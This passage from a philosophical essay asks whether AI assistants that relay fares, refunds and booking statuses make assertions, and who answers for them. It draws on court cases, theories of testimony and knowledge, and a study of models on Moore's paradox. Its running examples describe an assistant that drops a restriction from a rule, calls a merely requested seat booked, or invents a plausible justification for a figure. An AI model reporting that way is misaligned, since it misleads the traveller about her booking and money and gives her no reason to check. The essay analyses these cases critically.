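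The claim about latitude is also open to question. When an airline clerk tells a traveller "Your refund is €412", the statement commits the airline because of the clerk's job, and the traveller will hold the airline to that amount whatever its managers think. The clerk isn't reporting what the airline believes, since it may have no view about the refund until the clerk works it out. Similarly, the shopkeeper needn't be able to punish Lisa if she misstates what her father wants, since he can take the matter up with Bart.

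So a proxy might have some freedom over the content of a statement while its force comes entirely from the principal. Green and Michel suggest that the proxy still needs representations of how things are and of how they should be changed, and that it must be able to draw inferences from them. A system that represents a marble as being in the bowl should be able to infer that the marble isn't in the cup. Similarly, a travel assistant that represents a seat as merely requested shouldn't tell the traveller that it is booked. These requirements are much weaker than Grice's, but whether a system meets them depends on the system itself, and an airline can't change that by endorsing its answers.

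### Who owes the traveller an answer

Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that the company behind a chatbot often isn't the right party to hold to the chatbot's statements. If you tell a friend that the bank is open on Sundays, you owe it to that friend, and normally to no one else, to be right and to have a good reason for what you said. A speech act responsibility gap arises when a chatbot makes such a statement and nobody can appropriately bear that obligation.

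The idea comes from an older debate about machines that learn. In 2004, Andreas Matthias described a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. It seems unfair to blame the manufacturer, which could neither predict nor control this. Critics such as Tigard and Köhler reply that such events are best seen as accidents, for which there may be nobody to blame. Löhr thinks this reply fails for chatbots because we can only describe what they do as stating, promising and so on, and these descriptions imply that somebody has taken on a commitment.

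Löhr imagines a future version of Amazon's Alexa that keeps learning after a customer buys it. If the customer orders chocolate through Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes her an apology, and Löhr accepts that Alexa is only Amazon's proxy here. But suppose she tells Alexa to turn the oven on at 6 pm and comes home to cold food. Amazon can say that the device isn't defective and still has to learn. Löhr thinks Amazon can say the same if Alexa tells her that the sun is shining and it isn't. He concludes that we must either extend the notion of responsibility to cover some chatbots or accept that they don't really speak, and he prefers the former.

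The oven example doesn't show that Amazon asserted nothing. Amazon chose to sell a product whose statements it can't predict, and principals often can't predict what their proxies will say. Few people would complain to a broadcaster about one wrong weather forecast, but the broadcaster still made the forecast. Similarly, Amazon might have asserted what Alexa said about the sun.

Löhr is right that the obligation is owed to a particular listener, but it doesn't follow that whatever produced the sentence owes it. The airline owes the refund only to this traveller, and it can owe her a correction in the same way. His argument from our vocabulary is also weak, because people say that a clock "tells" the time without supposing that anyone has promised them anything.

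Löhr's argument works best for a companion that keeps adapting to its owner and talks about everything. The operator of a travel assistant chooses the model, the tools and often the pages it may search, so the operator has much more control over the relayed statements than Amazon has over Alexa in Löhr's example. Also, if the assistant itself were responsible, the traveller couldn't recover any money from it, because it has none.

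### What courts have decided

In 2013, Nickel imagined a company whose automated system sold airline tickets at old prices after a price rise. The company might then say that the agreements weren't binding because they didn't reflect its intentions. Air Canada later made a similar argument before a tribunal in British Columbia, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had told a passenger that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket, but the airline's web page on bereavement travel ruled this out for trips already taken. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal treated it as part of the airline's website and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation.

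A German court has rejected a similar defence, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). A chatbot on a cosmetic medicine company's website had allegedly described the company's two doctors as specialists in fields such as aesthetic medicine, which they were not. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the doctors, who are also the company's managing directors, responsible for what the chatbot told consumers, whatever data it had drawn on. The court prohibited the false claims but allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

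In both cases, a company's chatbot was describing the company's own services, where the proxy view faces the fewest problems. A Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with its search results, is closer to the case of the assistant that summarises somebody else's fare page. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the overviews had falsely linked two publishers to scams and subscription traps. The system had mixed them up with other companies and made connections that none of the linked pages contained.

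Munich's Regional Court I held on 28 May that such overviews are the operator's own content, not search results (LG München I, 2026). Google was therefore directly liable and couldn't rely on the protections for hosting services and search engines. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) lists the court's reasons: the overviews have their own wording, they contained claims found in no source, and treating them as search results would leave the victims without a remedy. The preliminary injunction carries fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

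Google's defence resembles a reporter's. The company says the overviews are designed to "reflect" information on the web and that people can check the sources. The court replied that summaries would be pointless if users had to check them all, according to Semafor's *German court rules on Google AI liability*. It also described the overview as "a self-contained statement with independently understandable content", in a passage quoted in Android Authority's *Court actually holds Google responsible for everything AI Overviews get wrong* (2026), and noted that nothing in it warned of unreliable content. Google was thus defending a flat statement as if it had attributed it to a source. The court added that only Google could compare its statements with the pages behind them, as The Decoder reports. The judgment wasn't final in June 2026, and Google was contesting it, according to MediaPost's *Google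 Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

The court's reasons would probably all apply to an assistant that drops "on most fares". The traveller has read a new sentence, no source makes its unrestricted claim, and she can't blame the page's author, who stated the rule correctly. If the page had been wrong and the assistant had summarised it faithfully, only the reason about the assistant's own wording would clearly apply.

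DLA Piper found no similar decision in the United States. A 2025 California law, AB 316, stops defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

### Liability without assertion

Courts decide who must pay compensation or stop a practice, and they can have good reasons that have little to do with who asserted what. The Munich court's concern for victims without a remedy, for example, would apply equally if the overview were a malfunction and nobody had asserted its contents. The two doctors in the Hamm case are responsible for sentences they may never have seen.

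Two American cases described in *The Listener's First Amendment* show that a company's liability for a chatbot's output does not depend only on whether the output is speech, or whose speech it is. In a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge let product defect claims go ahead while declining to decide whether the chatbot's output was speech. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court has considered the question. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had invented an account that named a radio host as an embezzler. The judge applied ordinary defamation law, as though OpenAI had published the account itself, but ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because she found that the statement had no defamatory meaning.

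But legal decisions do affect who asserts what in the long run. Nickel expects them to influence how listeners understand artificial speech and how seriously they take it. Ludwig's account suggests why this matters, because a spokesperson's role depends partly on what both the principal and the audience accept. A court can't authorise the assistant on the airline's behalf. But if an airline loses such a case and keeps the assistant on its website, and its customers know it must honour the answers, its claim that it never authorised the assistant to speak for it is no longer very convincing.

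## The view that the system asserts, fully or in part, without understanding

Even if an airline is speaking through its assistant, the assistant may also be saying something itself. Some philosophers think it is, at least in part. The obvious objection is that the assistant may not understand what it passes on. Their best reply is that people also often pass on things they don't understand.

### What speaks for the assistant

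Even Butlin and Viebahn accept that a chatbot's outputs can have the function of informing people. Williams and Bayne count this in favour of the view that chatbots assert, because many accounts similarly describe assertion as speech that aims at truth or serves to give hearers true beliefs. But a thermometer also has the function of informing people, so this reason is weak on its own.

Unlike a thermometer, a chatbot also produces sentences that aren't reports. Suppose the traveller asks the assistant for a sample confirmation email, and it writes "Your new seat is booked". Nobody thinks it has told her anything about her seat, but she would take the same words as news if she had asked about her booking. Williams and Bayne think it is most natural to describe this difference as we do for people, as a change in the force of the words. Researchers who worry about "hallucination" already talk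 this way, since they mean falsehoods that a model presents as fact and worry much less about falsehoods in a requested story.

If the traveller asks where €412 came from, the assistant can also show its calculation, and if she pastes in fare conditions that promise less, it can withdraw the figure. Williams and Bayne find that advanced chatbots meet the usual expectations of an asserter impressively, though far from perfectly, including that they won't contradict themselves a moment later. They rightly don't infer from this behaviour alone that chatbots assert. A withdrawal counts in the assistant's favour only if it responds to reasons, and an assistant that gave up a correct figure whenever a user sounded doubtful would just be compliant.

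### Theories with the human parts taken out

If a machine does much of what asserters do but fails philosophers' conditions for assertion, the conditions may be wrong. Cappelen and Dever predict that anyone who applies existing theories of assertion to machines will find the theories "parochial", because they build in features that merely happen to belong to human speakers. They propose identifying which parts of a theory made for humans depend on how humans do what the theory describes, then restating the theory without those parts.

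Cappelen and Dever try the method on a simpler act, predication, which means attributing a property to something. The philosopher Peter Hanks treats predication as a kind of sorting, and he finds it even in wasps trained to fly to things that smell of TNT. Cappelen and Dever suggest that a mental act is a predication because of its function, which is to produce judgements that guide action. Since this description doesn't require a human mind, the neural network that refused Lucie her mortgage could predicate "high risk" of her.

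Asserting seems to take more than attributing a property to something, because we can do that without committing ourselves, as when we imagine a white wall painted red. Cappelen and Dever only outline a project for explaining what more it takes. The project is to work out what it would be for a machine to follow each of the proposed norms of assertion, then choose the notion of assertion that gives the most knowledge to the people who interpret the machine. They find Williamson's knowledge norm tempting on those grounds. But they leave the work to others, partly because Cappelen doubts that assertion is a real category and Dever is sympathetic to Hanks's view that predicating already involves commitment.

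Williams and Bayne think the project is unlikely to succeed. Someone would have to build the revised theory and show that it beats the existing ones by agreed standards, and Williams and Bayne aren't convinced that the existing ones are too human-centred. It's also hard to know which features of human speakers the theory should drop. Vocal cords are clearly a human peculiarity, but having something to lose might be either another peculiarity or what makes assertions worth relying on. Choosing whatever maximises the interpreter's knowledge suits a traveller who wants to know her refund, but it doesn't obviously preserve anybody's duty to put things right when the figure is wrong.

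Theories of testimony can be treated the same way. They usually require a testifier to have intentions, to be assessable as a rational and responsible agent, and to be a possible object of trust. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, accepts that machines meet none of these requirements and proposes a separate concept, "AI-testimony", that doesn't include them. To count as AI-testimony, an output must state a proposition or let the hearer infer one. An AI must have generated it and an algorithm delivered it, with no human directly involved, and receiving it must feel like being told something by a person. Freiman defends leaving out intentions with Jennifer Lackey's example of Sylvia Plath's posthumously published diaries, from which readers can learn things that Plath wasn't trying to tell them.

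One of Freiman's examples of AI-testimony is a relayed statement. Helen, a virtual assistant for questions about COVID-19, could tell a user that 2,414,347,324 vaccine doses had been given by 21 June 2021. The figure came from a World Health Organization dashboard, and no human had thought of that sentence or decided to send it. Freiman doesn't count a defibrillator's spoken instructions as AI-testimony, because its makers wrote them in advance.

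By these conditions, the refund figure and the seat message are AI-testimony. If the assistant copies the rule about changes word for word from a page that a person wrote, it is presumably just passing on that person's testimony, like a phone reading out a text message. But by dropping "on most fares", the assistant makes the testimony its own.

Freiman's definition is too generous as it stands. Under it, a hearer gains knowledge when these conditions hold and the statement is true, so an assistant that made up €412 and happened to be right would qualify. The definition also requires no understanding, so a program that fills the gaps in "The train from X will enter platform Y in Z minutes" could qualify too. Responsibility stays with the people and institutions behind the system, and Freiman leaves the question of how to divide it among them to future work. The concept names what the traveller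 receives, but someone who denies that the assistant asserts anything could accept it without changing her mind.

### Toddlers and thermometers

Williams and Bayne think that current chatbots are proto-asserters, which are speakers that have only some of the features of assertion, or have them in a partial and faltering form. They apply the same term to a toddler who says "zoo!" when asked what she did today. It's hard to say whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo, just as it's hard to say whether a child who can take a few hesitant steps is a walker yet. She seems to be doing what her older brother does when he says that he went to the zoo. But she may have only a rough idea of what the word means, she is bad at keeping track of what other people know, and she doesn't care about her reputation for accuracy.

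The proposal lets Williams and Bayne reinterpret the objections to chatbot assertion as evidence that chatbots have the relevant features in part. For example, a model trained only on text has never seen anything red, but a blind person can grasp much of what "red" means by knowing what follows from something being red. On belief, they cite experiments by Marks and Tegmark, who found directions in the internal activity of two LLaMA models that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting the activity along those directions made the models treat false statements as true and true statements as false. The evidence is weakest on reasoning about other minds, where models do well on some tests but fail on slight variations. Williams and Bayne reply that children under three arguably lack this ability too.

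They don't claim that chatbots are just like toddlers. They think it plausible that toddlers are closer than chatbots to full assertion, but they hold that chatbots grasp the norms of assertion much better.

Green and Michel doubt that anything can be a speech act to a degree, since promising and betting seem to be all or nothing. Williams and Bayne answer that the abilities behind assertion develop piece by piece. Both could be right. Children learn to bet gradually, but any particular bet may still be either binding or not.

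A more awkward objection is that the category of proto-assertion admits a thermometer with a feedback button, which, like chatbots, partly meets the conditions for being sanctionable. Williams and Bayne reply that the thermometer has almost none of the other features. It can't defend a reading or switch to telling a story, and it has no states that resemble beliefs. If it had all of these features, they say, it would no longer seem so clear that it falls short of proto-assertion. This reply excludes the thermometer, but only by making proto-assertion depend on a long list of features, and Williams and Bayne don't say how much each one counts. One assistant might argue fluently but never correct its mistakes, while another is clumsy in conversation but corrects its mistakes reliably. A traveller waiting for a refund would much prefer the second, but the account doesn't rank the two.

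The comparison with toddlers is also misleading in one respect. A parent who hears "Zoo!" can tell that a toddler is speaking, and will ask the nursery if they need to know where the child has been. "Your refund is €412" is worded as an airline clerk would word it, so the wording gives the traveller no reason to check it. We also don't hold toddlers to what they say. If proto-assertion creates only a partial obligation, the traveller still needs somebody else to answer for the rest.

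### Speakers who don't know what they are saying

Human speech suggests that people can assert something while understanding little of it. The philosopher François Recanati describes a pupil who learns from his teacher that Cicero's prose is full of "synecdoches" and repeats it. The pupil doesn't know that a synecdoche is a figure of speech that names a part to mean the whole, such as "all hands on deck". He still seems to have made a claim about synecdoches that could be false.

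Thuns (2020), in *Semantic Deference and Groundedness*, explains such cases by semantic deference, in which other speakers' understanding determines what a person's word means. Recanati's version gives the pupil a concept along the lines of "whatever my teacher means by 'synecdoche'". Andrew Woodfield pointed out that this plainly misdescribes some conversations. Suppose the teacher is confused and applies the word to metonymies, a wider class that includes "the crown" for the monarchy. On Recanati's version, the pupil has then really said that Cicero's prose is full of metonymies. A linguist who tells him "No, very few of them are synecdoches" does not contradict him, and when the pupil accepts the correction, he hasn't changed his mind about anything.

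Thuns avoids the problem by distinguishing semantic deference from epistemic deference, which is relying on other people for one's reasons. The pupil relies on his teacher for a reason to believe the claim, but he relies on experts in rhetoric generally for the meaning of the word. Similarly, Tyler Burge describes a patient who thinks that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so the patient's belief is false, but it is still about arthritis because he uses the word with its medical meaning. In a variant of the case, a doctor who has many false beliefs about arthritis diagnoses it correctly, and the patient can repeat the diagnosis without repeating the doctor's false beliefs.

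We also hold speakers to the public meaning of their words even when they had something else in mind. In Thuns's example, someone says there are courgettes in the fridge when there are only cucumbers. It doesn't help the speaker to say they meant cucumbers.

Listeners treat the assistant's words in the same way. If it writes "booked", they take that to mean booked, whatever goes on inside the model. Thuns treats deference largely as a disposition to accept correction, and a chatbot will usually accept a correction about what a word means, at least for the rest of the conversation. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could object that the pupil intends to use a public word, whereas the model intends nothing. They may be right, but then the assistant's problem is that it has no intentions, and a better understanding of airline tickets wouldn't help.

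These cases don't show that a speaker can assert with no understanding at all. The pupil knows that Cicero wrote prose and that prose can contain synecdoches. Woodfield imagines a religious sect whose members say that Jesus Christ and John Lennon are "alpha-enlightened", although nobody, including the guru, understands the phrase. Recanati holds that a chain of deference must end with someone who uses the word without deferring, so the sect's claim has no content. Thuns rejects this as a condition on meaning, partly because experts can go on deferring to one another. The dispute doesn't affect "refund" and "booked", since many people know what they mean. It would matter if two AI agents coined a status like "soft-confirmed" and passed it on to travellers, and nobody could say what it meant.

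### Three failures of understanding

"It doesn't understand what it's saying" can mean that a speaker doesn't grasp the words, doesn't grasp the reasons for the claim, or can't answer follow-up questions about it. These failures can occur separately. A patient may know what arthritis is but not know why her doctor thinks she has it. An expert's recorded announcement can't answer questions, even though the expert understood both the words and the reasons.

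A capable assistant that says "Your refund is €412" probably understands the words. It can explain what a refund is and that the traveller won't get it twice. It may, however, lack a reason for the 80% used to calculate the refund. If the fare conditions are in its context, it can cite them, but if it picked a percentage that seemed typical of airlines, it has no good ground for the amount. Asking "Why 80%?" may not reveal this, because a language model may make up a plausible justification on the spot, whereas a pupil who can't say what a synecdoche is will probably go quiet or mention his teacher.

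The assistant that says "changes are free until 24 hours before departure" may not have understood the words it left out, "on most fares". Anyone who understands them can see that the rule might not cover this ticket. The page gives the assistant reason to state the restricted rule, but not the unrestricted one. A follow-up question is more useful here than in the refund case. If the traveller asks "Does that include my fare?" and the assistant goes back to the page, restores the restriction and looks up her ticket, it understood the rule well enough and worded its first answer badly. If it just says yes, it has failed on all three counts.

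The assistant may fully understand "your new seat is booked", including the difference between a booked seat and a requested one. But its evidence for the statement is weak, because it has only the booking agent's word and can't see that the reservation system returned "request received". If the agent didn't supply a confirmation number, the assistant can't give one, but it can ask the agent for it, as a clerk would call a colleague.

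None of this seems enough to stop the statements from being assertions. The pupil asserts without fully grasping his words, and patients tell friends about diagnoses they couldn't defend. An assistant that can't answer follow-up questions can still name its source, and for Marsili "the booking agent confirmed it" would be an adequate answer. If the assistant isn't asserting, it is probably for another reason critics give, such as having no intentions or nothing to lose. Poor understanding is a better reason to say that the assistant asserted something it shouldn't have.

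### Subjects that demand understanding

Some philosophers think that a speaker who knows something only because somebody told her, and knows nothing else about the matter, may not be entitled to state it flatly. Gordon (2023), in *Understanding of the norm of political discourse*, defends a stricter rule for politics, under which even knowing something isn't enough to entitle a speaker to assert it.

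Her main example is Sam, a president's press secretary, who has to brief reporters on a cyberattack that threatens the electrical grid of the eastern seaboard. He barely understands any of the material, so he memorises the three-page briefing with an elaborate mnemonic. Everything he says is accurate, and the reporters come away with a clear understanding of the threat. Unusually, they ask no follow-up questions. Gordon thinks that Sam's assertions are still defective.

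Gordon starts from the liberal idea that political institutions are legitimate only if citizens can endorse them for reasons of their own. Someone who votes as a reliable friend tells her to may know which policy is best, but she has no such reasons. Political beliefs held purely on trust are therefore defective, even when they amount to knowledge. Gordon thinks the function of assertion is to produce good beliefs in hearers, so the function of political assertion is to produce understanding. Speakers normally do that by understanding the subject themselves. Gordon compares Sam to a heart that moves at random and happens to pump blood. Such a heart does what hearts are for, but it is malfunctioning because it won't keep doing so reliably.

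One might worry that most political speech would then break the norm. Gordon answers that understanding comes in degrees, that the norm may require only a modest level of it, and that a norm can still hold even if people often break it.

The traveller's refund isn't a political matter, so this norm doesn't apply to it. It would apply if she asked the assistant whether governments should weaken passengers' rights to compensation. An assistant that relayed a campaign group's argument might be in Sam's position. But Sam is unreliable because he couldn't have defended his claim under questioning, and an assistant might be able to. Gordon draws on Alison Hills, for whom understanding includes being able to draw conclusions about similar cases and to tell when a different conclusion would hold. We can test an assistant for that ability by changing the details of the question. If it passes reliably,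 it serves the purpose of Gordon's norm, even if somebody insists that it doesn't really understand.

Her argument from normal functioning is also inconclusive, because an artificial heart works quite differently from a natural one and nobody calls it defective for that reason.

### Listeners who accept what they don't understand

Many listeners accept claims they don't understand. After Eben Byers fell on a train in 1928, his physician recommended Radithor, a tonic of radium salts in water. Promoters of radioactive cures claimed that "Alpha rays" set up "revitalizing forces" in the glands. Deigan (2022), in *Stupefying*, suggests that Byers and his physician would probably have gone along with such claims without understanding them. Byers drank some 1,400 bottles in two years and lost his jaw as a result.

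Deigan says that a speaker "stupefies" a listener when the listener accepts an assertion without understanding it. He argues that the listener accepts the claim itself rather than a vaguer one. Suppose an islander in North Carolina advises a visitor against a cottage because "its pizer is all whopperjawed" (its porch is crooked), and the visitor says "Oh, okay". The visitor can then ask whether the cottage down the road has a whopperjawed pizer too. "Yes, its air conditioning is broken" would be a wrong answer, so the two must now be taking for granted something more specific than that the first cottage has a fault.

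Like the visitor, the travel assistant accepts a report from the page or the booking agent. It then passes the report on to the traveller. If the visitor can accept "whatever the islander just said", he can presumably repeat it to his family on the same terms, as the pupil does with his teacher's sentence. This is risky because someone who doesn't understand a claim can't see what would count against it. An assistant that doesn't know how "booked" differs from "requested" has no reason to ask the booking agent which of the two the airline confirmed.

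Deigan doesn't think accepting claims in this way is always a mistake. "I have no idea what that means, but okay" is a reasonable response when the obscure part only explains some advice, but not when it specifies what to do. Similarly, the traveller can accept the €412 figure without understanding the surcharge rule behind it. But she needs to know whether "24 hours before departure" counts back from the scheduled time or the delayed one, because she has to act on it.

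### Telling asserting from reading aloud

A system could understand a statement's content without understanding what it takes to assert it. G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" can be true but is absurd to assert. The usual explanation is that a speaker who asserts the first half presents herself as believing it, and the second half denies that she does. The absurdity disappears if she is reading the first half aloud from a worksheet. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao et al., 2026) used this difference between asserting and reading aloud to test whether language models respond to the act as well as the words.

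They gave twelve models Moorean sentences built from 200 propositions, such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". Eleven of the models were open-weight, from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, and the twelfth was Claude Haiku 5.5. The prompts attributed each sentence to a fictional speaker, Robin, and asked whether what she said made sense. For comparison, Robin also said coherent sentences ("p, but that's okay") and contradictions ("p, but it isn't"). Overall, the models accepted the Moorean sentences less often than the coherent ones and more often than the contradictions, as people do. Rewording the Moorean sentences didn't make any family of models accept them more often, so the models weren't rejecting them just because the wording was familiar.

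The experimenters then put the same sentence in a different situation. A teacher asks pupils to read out the line on their worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads out her line, "The side gate is closed", and adds that she doesn't believe it. The experimenters used two controls to check whether the classroom makes any sentence more acceptable. In one, Robin says the coherent sentence. In the other, she says "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", and the first half of that sentence isn't on her worksheet. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, in how often models said that the sentence made sense.

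| What Robin says in the classroom | Models reasoning first | Models answering directly |
|---|---|---|
| Moorean sentence, first half read aloud | +53 | +40 |
| Coherent sentence | +6 | +15 |
| Moorean sentence, first half not on the worksheet | −4 | +10 |

Most of the models do therefore distinguish asserting from reading aloud. Zheng and colleagues went on to ask whether they do so by thinking about the speaker. In the framework they used, a listener who hears an utterance u judges how likely it is that the speaker is in state s by

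L(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S(u | s),

where P(s) is how likely the state was beforehand and S(u | s) is how likely a speaker in that state is to say u. If the speaker would never say u in some state, the listener should rule that state out. The experimenters described twelve states to each model, which varied in what Robin had seen, what she believed and what she was doing. They asked separately what Robin would say in each state and which state she was likely to be in when she said the Moorean sentence.

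The two sets of answers were consistent across all the states in only four of the 24 combinations of model and reasoning setting. When the models reasoned first, they accepted between 27% and 58% of the states that their own answers about Robin should have excluded, depending on the model family. Without reasoning, the range was 2% to 34%. Zheng and colleagues also looked at 1,741 reasoning traces. When Robin's sentence came without a context, the models rejected it in 70% of the traces by citing Moore's paradox or the rule that sincere assertion implies belief. The models did not work out in any trace what Robin could assert from her evidence and beliefs. The researchers conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, but they treat the traces only as further behaviour, because a trace may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

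Most of the models also expected Robin to assert what she believes, even against her evidence. If she had seen the engineering evidence that a skywalk is safe but couldn't bring herself to believe it, they expected her to say it isn't safe. Philosophers who defend selfless assertion would allow her to say it is safe, which seems the better rule for an assistant whose calculator gives a different answer from its first guess.

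These results fit Williams and Bayne's suggestion that chatbots have a partial grasp of the norms of assertion, although citing a rule about a well-known paradox is more like book knowledge than a toddler's grasp of those norms. The models were fairly small, and larger ones may do better. Most importantly, the models were judging Robin, and the prompt told them whether she was reading aloud. Nobody tells the traveller whether "changes are free until 24 hours before departure" is the assistant's own claim or a line it is reading from a page, so the assistant would have to make that distinction in its own sentences without being asked.

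## Saying only what one knows

Suppose an airline clerk sees only "request received" on her screen but tells a customer that his seat is booked. On Williamson's view, she has broken the norm of assertion, even if the booking goes through a minute later, because she didn't know the seat was booked when she said so. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his comparison of someone who asserts what they don't know to someone who gives a command without the authority to give it.

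People also criticise assertions for being rude or irrelevant. In *Knowing and Asserting* (1996), Williamson treats politeness and relevance as general standards that happen to apply to assertion. He holds that only the constitutive norm is special to assertion, and his case that this norm requires knowledge rests largely on how people talk.

### Challenges, denials and lottery tickets

If the assistant writes "Your new seat is booked", the traveller can ask "How do you know?", even though the sentence doesn't mention knowledge. Peter Unger noticed that people rarely treat this question as out of line, and that "I never claimed to know" is not an acceptable answer. A speaker who replies "Well, it's probably booked" has retreated to a weaker claim. Williamson adds that asking "Do you know that?" openly questions the speaker's authority, and saying "You don't know that!" denies it. If assertion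 requires knowledge, all these responses are relevant. The norm also explains why "I don't know" is a normal answer to "Is my seat booked?", which doesn't mention knowledge either.

People also commonly challenge assertions with "That's not true" and "You don't believe that", which might seem to favour a norm of truth or of belief. Turri replies in *Objections and Replies* that knowledge requires both truth and belief, so these challenges also cast doubt on whether the speaker knows. "Are you certain?" is harder for him to explain if people can know things without being certain of them. He suggests that being certain is roughly knowing that one knows. He also points out that people ordinarily ask for the time with "Do you know what time it is?", not "Are you certain what time it is?"

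None of this rules out relaying, since a speaker can answer "How do you know?" by naming a reliable source.

Williamson's norm also explains a close relative of Moore's paradox. "Your new seat is booked, but I don't know whether it is" sounds absurd because a speaker who asserts the first half presents herself as knowing it. But "The booking agent reports that your seat is booked, but I don't know whether it is" makes sense and would be useful to the traveller. To say this, the assistant needs to know only what the agent reported, and it has that message in its context.

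The last observation concerns lotteries. The organisers have drawn the winner from a million tickets but haven't announced it, and someone tells a ticket holder flatly, "Your ticket has lost." Many people find this improper, even though the chance of error is one in a million. Defenders of the norm explain that the speaker doesn't know the ticket has lost, and they conclude that a very high probability isn't enough to make an assertion proper.

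Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 seat requests succeed, and that a booking agent writes "seat booked" whenever it sends a request. A traveller could reasonably object that nobody had checked whether hers succeeded. She would probably accept a confirmation from a reservation system that shows the wrong status once in 500 times, even though that error rate is twice as high. The knowledge norm can explain the difference if a record of her own seat gives knowledge and a general success rate doesn't.

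Lottery examples are the weakest of these supports for the knowledge norm. Matthew Weiner, who thinks assertion requires only truth, attributes the impropriety of lottery assertions to general expectations about conversation. Turri firmly defends the norm, but he writes that the lottery examples never impressed him and leaves them out of his case for it.

### Passing on knowledge without having it

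On a simple view of testimony, listeners can get knowledge only from speakers who have it. On this view, if an AI assistant can't know anything, a traveller can't come to know an airline's fares from the assistant, even though the airline knows them.

One of Lackey's examples suggests that this picture is wrong. Stella is a devout creationist who teaches science to nine- and ten-year-olds. She recognises that the scientific evidence overwhelmingly favours evolution, and she teaches her class that humans evolved from more ape-like ancestors, although she doesn't believe it. Her pupils seem to learn that humans evolved. If knowledge requires belief, they have learned it from someone who doesn't know it. (Turri disputes the description, because most people he surveyed thought that Stella does believe and know what she teaches.)

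If the pupils do learn from Stella, it is presumably because her lesson depends on the evidence and not on her faith. Had the evidence pointed the other way, she would have taught something else. The same test works for an assistant with no beliefs. If the calculator had returned 360.50, the assistant would almost certainly have written "€360.50", so its sentence depends on the calculation. But an assistant that drops "on most fares" from its sentence about changes would have written the same sentence if the page had covered all fares, so the traveller can't learn from it whether the rule has exceptions. And if the booking agent writes "seat booked" for requests and confirmations alike, the assistant can't tell from the message which one it was.

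So an assistant might break Williamson's norm by giving the traveller knowledge that the assistant itself doesn't have. The airline might instead be the one asserting, through the assistant, and the norm would then apply to what the airline knows. Its reservation system shows only a request, so the airline doesn't know that the seat is booked either. Whether it knows the refund amount is less clear. Its fare conditions and sales records together determine the amount, but nobody at the airline has worked it out, so the answer depends on whether a company knows what follows from its records.

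### What it would take for a model to know

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, adapted five philosophical accounts of knowledge to language models. On their account, a model believes p if it gives p high confidence relative to the alternatives, for example if it prefers "Berlin" to other cities as the capital of Germany. Some of the definitions use a stronger notion, belief⁺, which requires that the model also believe everything that follows from p and believe nothing that implies p is false.

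| Account, with the philosopher they cite | A model knows p if and only if |
|---|---|
| True belief (Sartwell) | p is true and the model believes⁺ p |
| Justified true belief (Nozick) | p is true, the model believes p, and the model or its inference is partly interpretable, for example because it can give a rationale |
| Knowledge as basic (Williamson) | the model has p in its "knowledge bank" |
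| Intellectual virtue (Zagzebski) | p is true, the model believes p, and only truthfulness motivates the belief |
| Predictive success (Austin) | the model probably has true belief⁺ in p and in the relevant claims that go with p |

Belief⁺ is too strict, since nobody believes everything that follows from what they believe. The version based on Austin is more practical because it covers only relevant consequences and tolerates some failures. For example, a traveller who paid €515 and gets €412 back loses €103. An assistant that states the refund correctly but then tells her she will lose €150 doesn't understand the refund well enough to know it.

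Tests of model knowledge have often been much easier than this. Fierro and colleagues describe a common procedure in which researchers give a model a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is" and count a correct completion as knowledge. A model can pass and still name a different city when the wording changes. Research on editing the facts stored in models goes further: if an edit moves the footballer Lionel Messi to a new team, researchers also check whether the model changes his league and the country where he lives. One could test relayed statements similarly by changing the calculator's result from 412 to 360.50 and checking whether the assistant also corrects the amount the traveller loses.

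As written, the definition based on justification requires a rationale but not a good one. It seems convenient for relaying because Fierro and colleagues list citing a source among the possible justifications, but they leave open which kinds of justification are valid. If the assistant took the 80% from a page of invented percentages and cited that page, it would count as knowing the refund whenever the figure happened to be right.

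The "knowledge bank" definition that Fierro and colleagues derive from Williamson is even less help in applying his norm. On what they call an extreme interpretation, a model knows whatever it outputs, so no assertion it made could violate the norm. Williamson holds that only truths can be known, a condition that this definition omits. Fierro and colleagues prefer a reading on which models have a separate component for knowledge, but they know of no research that has identified one.

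It is hard to say what it would mean for truthfulness to motivate a model. Fierro and colleagues suggest looking inside the model for a difference between recalling a fact and guessing it. They also mention Biran and colleagues, who exclude answers that a model can give without using critical parts of the question. One could test a relayed statement similarly by deleting the calculator's result from the context. If the assistant still writes "€412", it probably wasn't relying on the calculator.

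Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists and found that the two groups prefer different definitions, so anyone applying the knowledge norm to an assistant has to choose one. For relayed statements, a sensible definition would require truth, a reliable source, wording that depends on what the source returned, and consistent answers to the obvious follow-up questions. An assistant could meet these conditions for one sentence but not for the next.

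### Lucky answers and honest mistakes

Suppose the assistant finds the rule about ticket changes on a travel site that copies fare conditions from one airline to another without checking. By chance, the site is right about this traveller's ticket. The assistant's unhedged statement of the rule is true and does her no harm, but it breaks the norm, because a source like that doesn't give knowledge.

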